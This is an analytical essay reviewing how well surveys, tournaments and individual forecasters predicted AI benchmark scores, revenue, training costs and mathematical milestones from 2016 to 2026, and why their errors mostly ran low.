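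Forecasts from the 2022 wave were much less accurate. Alexander counts nine milestones that AI reached sooner than researchers expected and none that it reached later. However, three of the nine had already happened when AI Impacts sent out the survey. For example, an AI system had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median respondent expected this to happen in 2027. AI Impacts had kept the old questions so that the waves would be comparable. Respondents who got these wrong either hadn't heard about the results or doubted that anyone would ask about something already done.

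That leaves six real forecasts. ChatGPT reached five of the milestones about three months after the survey ended, when researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years. The sixth, writing a high-school history essay, came in 2023 instead of 2025. At least five of the six arrived before the date by which researchers gave them a 10% chance of arriving. About 29 tasks were still open, so if the forecasts were calibrated, around three tasks should arrive that early over the whole life of the forecasts, and fewer within a year. Progress did surprise the researchers, though one system caused most of the surprise. No milestone could have missed its median date when Alexander was writing in 2023, because the earliest median date in the 2022 wave was 2024.

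Researchers in 2022 seem to have predicted nearly the same wait for many tasks as their colleagues did in 2016. Across the 32 tasks, the predicted date moved later by a median of three years, although six years had passed. In 2016, "about seven years" was the right answer for the history essay. By 2022, AI could nearly do many of the tasks that sounded moderately hard, so a wait of several years was far too long. Respondents also had little idea of the order in which AI would achieve the tasks. Alexander puts the correlation between the tasks they expected soonest and the ones AI achieved at only 0.1 to 0.2.

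### Benchmark scores in 2022 and 2023

The best-known underestimate came from Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting contest, which began in the summer of 2021. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy, gave probability distributions for the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June 2022. According to Planned Obsolescence, they predicted about 13% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best score by that date was 50%. On MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, they predicted 57% and the result was 68%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals.

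The other two benchmarks, which test vision, attracted less attention. On recognising actions in videos, forecasters predicted 73.0% and the result was 75.3%. On classifying images subtly altered to fool the system, they predicted 70.4% and the result was 66.6%. Both forecasts were closer than those for language models, which forecasters badly underestimated.

The MATH result came from a single paper on Google's Minerva model, published one day before the deadline. Until then, the best published score was about 7%. If Steinhardt had set the deadline two days earlier, the forecast of 13% would have been an overestimate, at nearly double the record. But forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, so they misjudged progress by about three years regardless of the exact deadline in June.

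The next round went better for some forecasters. In June 2023 the records were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, both well within the distributions Steinhardt had registered a year earlier. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters predicted MATH well but again missed on MMLU, by a wide margin. Their median MMLU forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt publicly pointed out that combining two existing methods would already have given about 74% at the time of the forecast.

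*AI forecasting two years in* ranks Metaculus and Steinhardt first, followed by the XPT's AI experts, the XPT's superforecasters and finally Hypermind. The rankings of the two XPT groups are provisional. The tournament asked only about 2024 and 2030, so Steinhardt compared their 2024 forecasts with what Metaculus was predicting as of August 2023. The ranking is also based on only two benchmarks. Steinhardt found that his reasoning was less accurate than his numerical forecasts. For example, he had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data as well.

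### The 2022 tournament

Specialists and superforecasters in the XPT made their final forecasts after Minerva, but both groups still expected too little progress. Specialists gave the result AI achieved on MATH a 21.4% probability, and superforecasters gave it 9.3%. The figures were 25% and 7.2% for MMLU, and 43.5% and 20.1% for QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts. Across these three results and gold at the mathematical olympiad, the averages were 24.6% and 9.7%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. If a surprise is an outcome to which a group gave less than 10%, three of the four outcomes surprised the superforecasters and one, the olympiad, surprised the specialists.

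Forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake about AI. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. In both fields the specialists expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Their better results on AI could therefore come from general optimism about their own subjects as much as from knowledge.

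Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the tournament's 3rd percentile.

Two mechanical rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, were more accurate than the typical individual participant. Many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which favored these rules. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule, but the institute found no sign that the median beat trend extrapolation.

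Extending a trend also worked well for a later forecast about AI's own forecasting ability. ForecastBench compares language models with superforecasters on the same questions about real events. In late 2025 the best models were 0.017 Brier points behind the superforecasters, and the leading model score had improved by 0.015 in a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated from such data that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. By July 2026 they probably had, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, though the scores are too close to establish this firmly. That was a few months earlier than projected and well within the interval.

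### The 2025 survey

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked people to forecast how AI would develop by the end of the year. The median forecasts were good on most benchmarks, but 20 points too low on Cybench and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems where a score of 1 matches human experts, the median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13.

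The 421 respondents were not typical AI researchers. AI Digest recruited most of them through X and its newsletter, and half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030, far sooner than the researchers AI Impacts surveys. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) explains that OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Because o3 had sharply raised the FrontierMath record, the FrontierMath question was much easier for people who answered after the announcement. Respondents who expected HLMI later were slightly more accurate, but Epoch AI found that the difference was not statistically significant.

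Other people who expected rapid progress overestimated gains on SWE-bench Verified. The *AI 2027* scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% in a few months, by the middle of 2025. It reached only 74.5%, which the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* calls surprisingly slow.

Respondents were further off on the effects of AI outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on an outdated number for OpenAI, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Tripling the correct starting figure gives $19.2 billion, so the outdated number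 explains at most about $3 billion of the $14 billion gap.

But they overestimated how much public concern would grow. The median respondent predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%. The actual figure was about 0.6%. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents picked a small round number.

The survey's respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models are. The median forecast was a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, although three questions are too few to establish much. A fourth question, on persuasion, couldn't be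 scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

### Forecasts for 2026, with the year unfinished

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again for 2026, with questions on benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion (AI Futures Project, *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*). The questions can't fully resolve before the end of the year, but some other forecasts for 2026 already look too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits a forecast that METR's time horizon at 50% success would rise from about five hours to 24 by December. The forecaster had set that number above the long-run trend but a month later considered it too low.

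The forecasts in Planned Obsolescence had more mixed results. Its January list of milestones included solving the hardest problem at the 2026 mathematical olympiad, because every AI system had failed on the hardest one in 2025. In July, several systems got full marks. A game-design milestone on the same list was still clearly out of reach when the list was reviewed.

AI progress has also been faster than several LEAP forecasts. The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. In October 2026, Todd reported in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that his forecast had been higher than most. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and 94% by September 2026.

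Todd reports a similar miss on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. He forecast a top score of 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average forecast from experts, superforecasters and the public, but the best system scored 53% a year before that deadline. The two numbers may not be comparable, because the benchmark sorts its problems by difficulty and Todd doesn't label either number as covering only the hard problems. If the forecast was for the hard problems and the result was for the full set, the 30-point gap would greatly exaggerate the error.

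The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters' median forecast for METR's time horizon at 80% success at the end of 2026 was 3.5 hours, compared with 3.4 for experts and 3 for the public. Todd writes that most people expected three hours and that AI had reached that by April. However, METR's May measurement exceeded only the public's median forecast, though the other two will probably also prove too low. Todd's own forecast of six hours looks more accurate.

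Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. This underestimate may be due more to the data they were given than to their judgment. They had been shown a figure of 2% for current use, so they were predicting that use would double. The 2% figure was later revised to about 4.1%. If the 5.7% is comparable with that revised figure, use grew by only about 40%, and the panelists overestimated its growth.

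Revenue again exceeded the forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* predicted annualized revenue of only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies combined by December may be too high. Most forecasters predicted no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right.

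Todd counts five formal forecasts of his own. Three were or still are within his intervals, and two predicted much slower progress than occurred. He describes the forecasts as rushed, and five is a small sample. He also chose which forecasts to discuss in his essay after he knew how most of them were turning out, so the essay is better evidence that particular benchmark forecasts failed than that "almost everyone" underestimated AI.

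### A major open problem in mathematics

Forecasts about mathematics have moved unusually far. In 2016, researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066, but by 2022 they expected it in 2037. The hardest problems still seemed distant to them. According to Todd, the median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054 in the December 2024 survey. That was a few years later than in the previous year's survey, which put it 27 years away, or around 2050, while the date for HLMI moved five years earlier.

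In September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. If the solution is correct, AI reached the milestone about 28 years before the median forecast date. Todd writes that nobody had formally validated the solution as of late October, and that doing so could take several years. Under its two-year rule, the Clay Mathematics Institute can't recognise the solution before late 2028. The forecast should count as unresolved until mathematicians have checked the proof.

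Even if the proof fails, researchers' forecasts might have been far too cautious, because a different problem could meet the survey's description. By the summer of 2026, Planned Obsolescence had counted more than a dozen real open questions for which AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples, all confirmed by proof-checking software. Todd credits AI with solving hundreds more important problems by October, but that number relies on OpenAI's claims. Mathematicians would have to judge whether any of these problems is as significant as the survey's example.

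Some people predicted much faster progress in mathematics, with varying success. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, and that none did. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that AI would soon make major mathematical advances. The AI critic Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy". Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027 and now calls that forecast "woefully off".

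### Experts, superforecasters, the public and company leaders

In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. There is fairly good evidence that experts did better than superforecasters. They gave higher probabilities to all four AI results in the XPT, and Steinhardt reached the same ranking by another method. The gap had closed by 2026, when superforecasters' time-horizon forecasts were marginally higher than the experts'. A good record in forecasting geopolitics did not help much with forecasting AI benchmarks in 2022, but that may no longer be true.

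Expert groups also differed in accuracy. The conference authors who answered AI Impacts' survey in the summer of 2022 thought that ChatGPT's achievements were years away. The XPT's specialists, forecasting in the same months, did comparatively well on benchmarks. The XPT offered them prizes and let them revise their answers after debate, while AI Impacts' respondents answered dozens of questions just once. Steinhardt suspects that this kind of effort matters, as does self-selection, since experts who volunteer a forecast may be better informed. Inside knowledge also matters. One participant in both the XPT and the Hypermind contest skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score months before the public did.

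The poor accuracy of the XPT's public sample is for all subjects combined, not just AI. On AI alone, the sample's forecasts tend to be lower than the other groups', as with the time horizon, and lower forecasts have recently been further from the outcome.

The case for company leaders is the weakest. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. This is a rule of thumb drawn from public statements, which rarely include a probability or a precise definition. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* grades this as mostly false but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. Leaders know their companies' unreleased models and benefit from optimism, so their statements may be better informed and more biased than anyone else's.

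Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on questions that resolve within six to 24 months, with separate accuracy records for researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. This would rank the groups more reliably than comparing their accuracy on mostly different questions.

### Which forecasts get scored

Checking forecasts before their deadline makes unbiased forecasters look as if they underestimate progress. Suppose forecasters publish 100 well-calibrated medians for the best AI scores on 31 December, so that about 50 scores should end up above their medians and 50 below. By October, 30 scores might already be above their medians. The other 70 forecasts can't be counted as too high yet, because the scores may still rise, so the tally would be 30 underestimates and no overestimates. The overtaken LEAP forecasts and the mathematics forecast have this problem. An AI achievement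 in 2026 could show that a median date of 2054 was too late, but nobody can show that it was too early until 2054 has passed.

The choice of subject matters just as much. Researchers appear to have underestimated AI if only the language tasks from 2016 are scored, and to have overestimated it if only games and robotics are. People also revisit famous failures such as the MATH forecast more often than forecasts that were about right. Even the same forecasters can report opposite surprises within a few months. The AI Futures Project found SWE-bench progress surprisingly slow in 2025, but in April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that AI progress on coding tasks had been faster than they expected over the previous three to five months.

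Large sets of questions written in advance offer some protection and give a less dramatic picture. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) cites a 2021 study of 64 resolved Metaculus questions on AI, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters leaned towards faster progress than occurred. In 2019, Metaculus ran a tournament with the AI Index, using questions drawn from interviews about what policymakers need to know. The crowd's Brier score was 0.146 on the questions resolved by the time of *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020). Alexander reports an analysis of 1,373 Metaculus questions in which the crowd beat a simple base-rate formula by 0.88 points on the 56 AI questions and by 1.25 on questions in general. The smaller margin on AI may mean that AI is harder to forecast or that Metaculus asked harder questions about it.

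Most of those questions predate ChatGPT, so they can't show that forecasters are still unbiased, only that large underestimates haven't always been the norm. Scores can also change when a recorded outcome is corrected. Epoch AI first recorded the 2025 result on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which raised the forecasters' error from 6 points to almost 13.

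The forecasts in the table are group medians, with three exceptions. The 2016 total is the sum of the experts' probabilities, the olympiad figures are probabilities, and *AI 2027* is a scenario.

| Forecasts | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | Tasks feasible after 5.5 years, out of 32 | about 9 | 10 | Close |
| ESPAI 2022 | Five milestones that ChatGPT reached | 4 to 10 years | about 3 months | Much earlier |
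| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | about 13% | 50% | Much higher |
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 57% | 68% | Higher |
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | Classifying altered images, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Slightly lower |
| XPT, 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% (specialists), 2.3% (superforecasters) | Achieved July 2025 | Earlier |
| *AI 2027* | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Lower |
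| AI Digest, 2025 | FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | Close |
| AI Digest, 2025 | Cybench | 62% | 82% | Higher |
| AI Digest, 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | Lower |
| AI Digest, 2025 | Revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Much higher |
| AI Digest, 2025 | Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | about 0.6% | Lower |
| LEAP, 2026 | Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours by May | Not yet resolved |
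| ESPAI 2024 | Major open problem in mathematics | about 2054 | OpenAI claim, September 2026 | Much earlier if confirmed |

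## Why forecasters have tended to miss in the same direction

If forecasting errors were random, about as many forecasts would be too high as too low. Since 2021, more AI forecasts have been too low than too high, so forecasters probably shared some mistakes or lacked the same information. Several explanations have some evidence, but none explains every miss.

### Straight lines and S-shaped scores

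Benchmark scores can't go above 100%, and they often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits such a curve to leading models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, using the amount of computation used to train each model. A more flexible curve gave much the same result.

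Todd blames some of his low forecasts on overlooking this shape. He hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as one from 10% to 20%, and much larger than one from 10% to 12%. The log-odds scale shows why. The log-odds of a score p are

L = ln[p/(1 − p)]

On a log-odds scale, going from 2% to 4% is a step of 0.71 and going from 10% to 20% is a step of 0.81, but going from 10% to 12% is a step of only 0.20. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped when plotted in percentages, becomes a straight line on this scale.

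Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 2% to 4% in the first year, and its log-odds keep rising at the same rate, 0.71 a year. Ana predicts that the score will rise by two percentage points every year. Ben checks the score each year and predicts that the latest gain will repeat.

| Year | Actual score | Ana's forecast | Ben's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 6% | 6% |
| 3 | 15% | 8% | 12% |
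| 4 | 26% | 10% | 22% |
| 5 | 42% | 12% | 38% |
| 6 | 60% | 14% | 58% |
| 7 | 75% | 16% | 77% |
| 8 | 86% | 18% | 91% |

Ana falls further behind every year, while Ben's forecasts are too low until year 6 and too high after that. So straight-line thinking leads to underestimates mainly on new, hard benchmarks where AI still scores badly.

This mistake can't explain the most famous miss, on the MATH benchmark. The best published score had stayed at about 7% since the benchmark's release, so extending the trend would have given 7% on either scale. Forecasters predicted 13%, a rise of about 0.69 in log-odds, but the result was 50%, a rise of 2.59. They would have had to foresee a sudden change in the trend to get it right.

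### Spending on training

AI developers improve their models partly by spending more on computing power for training. In the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament, both superforecasters and specialists expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about $100–180 million, according to Planned Obsolescence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) estimates that leading training runs already cost about $500 million in computing power, and that the next generation will cost $1–10 billion.

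In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar calculates that the tournament's forecasts imply spending growth of 6–11% a year for superforecasters and 6–20% for experts, compared with Epoch AI's range of 34–91%. Spending that starts at $60 million reaches $106 million after six years at 10% annual growth, but about $1 billion at 60%.

Hadshar also put the tournament's forecasts into an Epoch AI model that estimates when AI will transform the economy. Epoch AI's own inputs gave a median date of 2036. The experts' forecasts for spending and algorithmic progress moved it to 2052, and the superforecasters' moved it to 2065. Spending growth made the most difference.

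The participants expected low spending for several reasons. One team observed that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. Another calculated that, on an earlier trend, the largest experiment of 2021 should have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. Others pointed to cutbacks at Meta and Google, a shortage of training text and the falling price of computing power. They had good grounds for rejecting the earlier trend, but the growth they predicted instead was far too slow.

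Low spending forecasts explain errors about 2030 better than errors about the next year or two, when growth has had less time to compound. The experts' median spending forecast for 2024 was $60 million, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for 2023, so it was too low by perhaps a year's growth. The superforecasters' median was $35 million. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* largely disregards the tournament's spending forecasts because those for both 2024 and 2030 already seemed so wrong.

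Participants also had doubts about AI that went beyond spending. Using the superforecasters' inputs, Epoch AI's model gave a 53% chance of AI transforming the economy by 2070, but when the organisers asked superforecasters directly, their median answer was 3.75%. For the experts, the figures were 65% and 16%. Many participants would probably have remained sceptical even if they had forecast spending more accurately.

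### Hedging between two trends

In early 2025, forecasters didn't know whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would continue. Todd often set his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the faster one, but progress continued at the faster rate.

Hedging of this kind can be reasonable. If Ana thinks a score will be either 40 or 80, with equal probability, a forecast of 60 minimises her expected squared error, although it is certain to be 20 points off. If she hedges on ten benchmarks and progress stays fast on all of them, she will be too low ten times. Those ten misses come from one uncertain judgment about the trend, so they don't show that she would be too low on average across many such situations.

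A middle estimate is harder to choose when a quantity grows exponentially. METR's time horizon would grow 11-fold in two years if it doubled every seven months, and 64-fold if it doubled every four. A forecaster who assumed the midpoint of 5.5 months would expect 21-fold growth, about a third of what the faster trend would produce.

Bengio and colleagues used the seven-month doubling time in their February 2026 report. AI could then complete 30-minute software tasks with 80% success, and they wrote that it could complete tasks of several hours by 2027 if the trend continued. METR published a figure of just over three hours in May 2026, but it had released a new version of its measure, so the two figures may not be fully comparable.

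Forecasters may also need time to recognise a new trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines results from many benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which the leading models improved by 0.55 units a year. But it cautions that the trend may already have changed, because every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering.

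Forecasters who hedge should still make their intervals wide enough. If Ana gives the faster trend a 50% chance, her 90% interval should include the score it would produce. Two of the five results Todd forecast fell outside his intervals, and he admits he also gave too little weight to a further acceleration.

### Out-of-date starting figures

When a quantity is growing fast, an old figure for it is almost always too low. If a company's revenue grows fivefold in a year, a figure from four months ago is about 40% below the current one. Forecasters who apply a sensible growth rate to the old figure will therefore forecast too low.

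Old or mistaken starting figures affected forecasts on the AI Digest survey's revenue question and LEAP's question about work hours, but the effect of such figures varies. AI Digest's survey first listed the best SWE-bench Verified score as 55% and added OpenAI's newer score of 71.7% several weeks later. Although Epoch AI found that some people with lower forecasts had reasoned from the 55% figure, the median forecast was still too high.

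Epoch AI also considered whether people had misunderstood the revenue question, but this probably explains little of the miss. The question asked for annualised revenue, which projects the current rate over a full year and is higher than the year's actual total when a company is growing. Of the 33 respondents who explained their forecasts, nine clearly meant annualised revenue, two clearly meant the year's total, and 22 were unclear. The survey's starting figure was annualised, so anyone who made a forecast by multiplying it would also have given an annualised figure.

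### Deference and sceptical habits

A reader of Planned Obsolescence's post checked how the XPT's training-cost forecasts changed during the tournament. After discussion, the superforecasters raised their forecasts slightly, while the experts, who had started much higher, lowered theirs and became less accurate. Another commenter suspected groupthink among superforecasters, who may have learned in earlier tournaments that deferring to one another helps.

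Simple deference doesn't explain the tournament's results on existential risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change the views of either specialists or superforecasters. If specialists generally deferred to superforecasters, the two groups should have moved closer together. Superforecasters may still have deferred to one another, but people with similar habits can also make the same mistake independently.

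Many forecasters habitually expect unusually fast growth to slow down. Training efficiency for image-recognition systems, the subject of one XPT question, had improved 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. One team wrote that such rates are hard to sustain and "usually revert to the mean", though it thought continued growth plausible because the technology was young. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters' forecasts implied improvement of between 1.2-fold and 1.6-fold a year, all below the past rate.

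On Cybench, the cybersecurity benchmark in AI Digest's survey, some forecasters stressed how hard the problems were instead of extending the trend. Many also thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores, because evidence that their models could carry out cyberattacks would bring more scrutiny. Epoch AI's account of these errors is a guess based on the few dozen people who explained their answers.

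The same caution made superforecasters more accurate than specialists on climate technology. Forecasters can't drop it only for the fields that will move fast, because they don't know in advance which fields those will be. But they can ask whether there is a specific reason for a trend to slow.

### Whether specific abilities can be foreseen

Some surprises may have been unavoidable. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argued that developers can predict a language model's overall performance but not its specific abilities. The paper measured overall performance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers increase a model's size, training data and computing power together.

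Performance on one task can change much more abruptly than overall performance. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion version got 8% right, and the 175-billion version got 80%. On MMLU, DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but the 280-billion version scored 60%. Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting performance on one task to predicting one day's weather, which is harder than predicting a seasonal average.

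An ability may go unnoticed until somebody tries the right input. The game AI Dungeon used a version of GPT-3 adapted for fantasy role-playing, but players found ways to make it discuss any topic. Forecasters can't give a probability for an ability that nobody has thought to ask about.

Later in 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper concluded that researchers can't predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

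Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit answer, gets each digit right with probability p, and scores only if all five are right. If errors in the digits are independent, its accuracy is

accuracy = p⁵

If a model's chance of getting each digit of a five-digit answer right, independently of the others, rises from 30% to 50%, 70% and 90%, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 0.2% to 3%, 17% and 59%. The average number of wrong digits falls evenly, from 3.5 to 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. Steady improvement can therefore look sudden when only fully correct answers are counted.

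Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with 0.24% accuracy has about a 78% chance of scoring zero on 100 problems, so it would probably seem to have no ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models more arithmetic problems, even the smallest model did better than chance. The sudden jumps also disappeared when they counted wrong digits in the same answers. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

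Their result doesn't cover every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at different stages of training on MMLU and a Chinese counterpart, C-Eval. Performance began to improve markedly only once loss fell below a threshold, even when the researchers used continuous measures such as the probability of the correct answer. Forecasters could use such a threshold, but only after a model has crossed it.

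A finer measure also may not be the one people care about. Someone using AI to add up a bill needs every digit to be right. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears suddenly on an all-or-nothing measure but gradually on a finer one. Forecasters can still use the finer measure as an early warning. In the five-digit example, they could track p and calculate when whole answers should become reliable.

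Bengio and colleagues write that specific abilities can emerge unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily. They cite models that became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. They report that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are and can't yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

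Recent research has tried to predict benchmark scores more directly. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) explores predicting them from a description of the test, before anyone runs a model on it. But *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) still described it as uncertain whether scaling laws could directly predict accuracy on particular tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extrapolates that the leading models will gain 1.8 units on its scale in the three years to October 2028, twice the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. This forecast covers general capability and doesn't identify which new tasks AI will be able to do.

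### Remedies and the risk of overshooting

Extending the current trend is a good starting point, and this rule did well when the Forecasting Research Institute scored the XPT. Forecasters still have to choose the scale and the period over which to measure the trend, and both choices would have mattered in 2025.

Taking the median of many forecasts also helped in the XPT, because individual errors partly cancel out. But a median can't remove an error that most forecasters share, and the tournament's median forecasts of training costs were far too low.

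Feedback on past mistakes may help too. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected his two main errors, hedging between trends and misjudging steps on a curve, and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. This is his own assessment of a small number of forecasts. Steinhardt's results also improved after his first contest, but on just two benchmarks.

Better data would probably improve forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory. Epoch AI suggests that respondents did worse on revenue and public concern partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. It recommends collecting more real-world measurements, though nobody has tested how much this would help.

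Forecasters who try to correct for past underestimates can go too far. Some who overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 argued that scores usually climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve. The models Epoch AI had run on the benchmark had solved 87% of the problems between them, so a single system would have had to solve slightly more than all of them combined to reach the median forecast of 88%.

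Planned Obsolescence may have made a similar mistake about spending. In 2023, after criticising the XPT's forecasts, the blog predicted that the largest training run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. If leading runs cost about $500 million in early 2026, as Bengio and colleagues estimate, the prediction was about double the actual cost, although the largest run may have cost more than that rough figure.

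Raising every forecast by the same amount wouldn't have helped much in 2025. On FrontierMath, OSWorld, Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, the median forecasts in AI Digest's survey were too low by an average of 6.5 points. Adding 6.5 points to each would have reduced the error on OSWorld and Cybench but increased it on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified. The average size of the error would have fallen only from 10.1 points to 9.8.

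## Does a high rate of surprises show that the field is moving fast?

When AI keeps beating forecasts, the field looks fast. The Metaculus contest essay on AI milestones turned this impression into an inference: if progress generally surprised forecasters, they should expect very powerful AI sooner. Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Experts expect AI to advance at its normal pace.
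2. Faster progress produces more advances that experts don't expect.
3. Therefore, frequent unexpected advances show that AI is advancing faster than normal.

Both premises hold in some circumstances. But experts' expectations change, and fast progress isn't the only thing that produces surprises.

### What pace experts expect

Experts have different ideas of a normal pace. By August 2026, AI progress had exceeded several of the LEAP panel's forecasts, but Lifland and colleagues found that it was still slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

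Experts don't always expect the next year to resemble the last, so even very fast progress may not surprise them. The best FrontierMath score rose twentyfold during 2025, and the median respondent to AI Digest's survey had predicted that rise almost exactly.

The same measurement can surprise some observers and not others, as reactions to a report from November 2026 show. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The blogger was not surprised, because AI companies had been describing such a speed-up for some time.

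### Calibrated forecasters at any speed

About 10 of every 100 outcomes are surprises that fall outside a calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals, whether AI is advancing slowly or quickly, because she raises her medians when she expects faster progress and widens her intervals when she is less sure of the pace. For 100 independent questions, the standard deviation of the number of surprises is √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3, so the same well-calibrated forecaster could have 6 surprises in one year and 14 in another by chance.

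A forecaster who expects about 10 surprises in 100 questions should expect about 30 in 300. A rise from 10 surprises last year to 30 this year may therefore reflect more questions rather than faster progress. Forecasting projects now ask far more questions about AI than they did in 2016.

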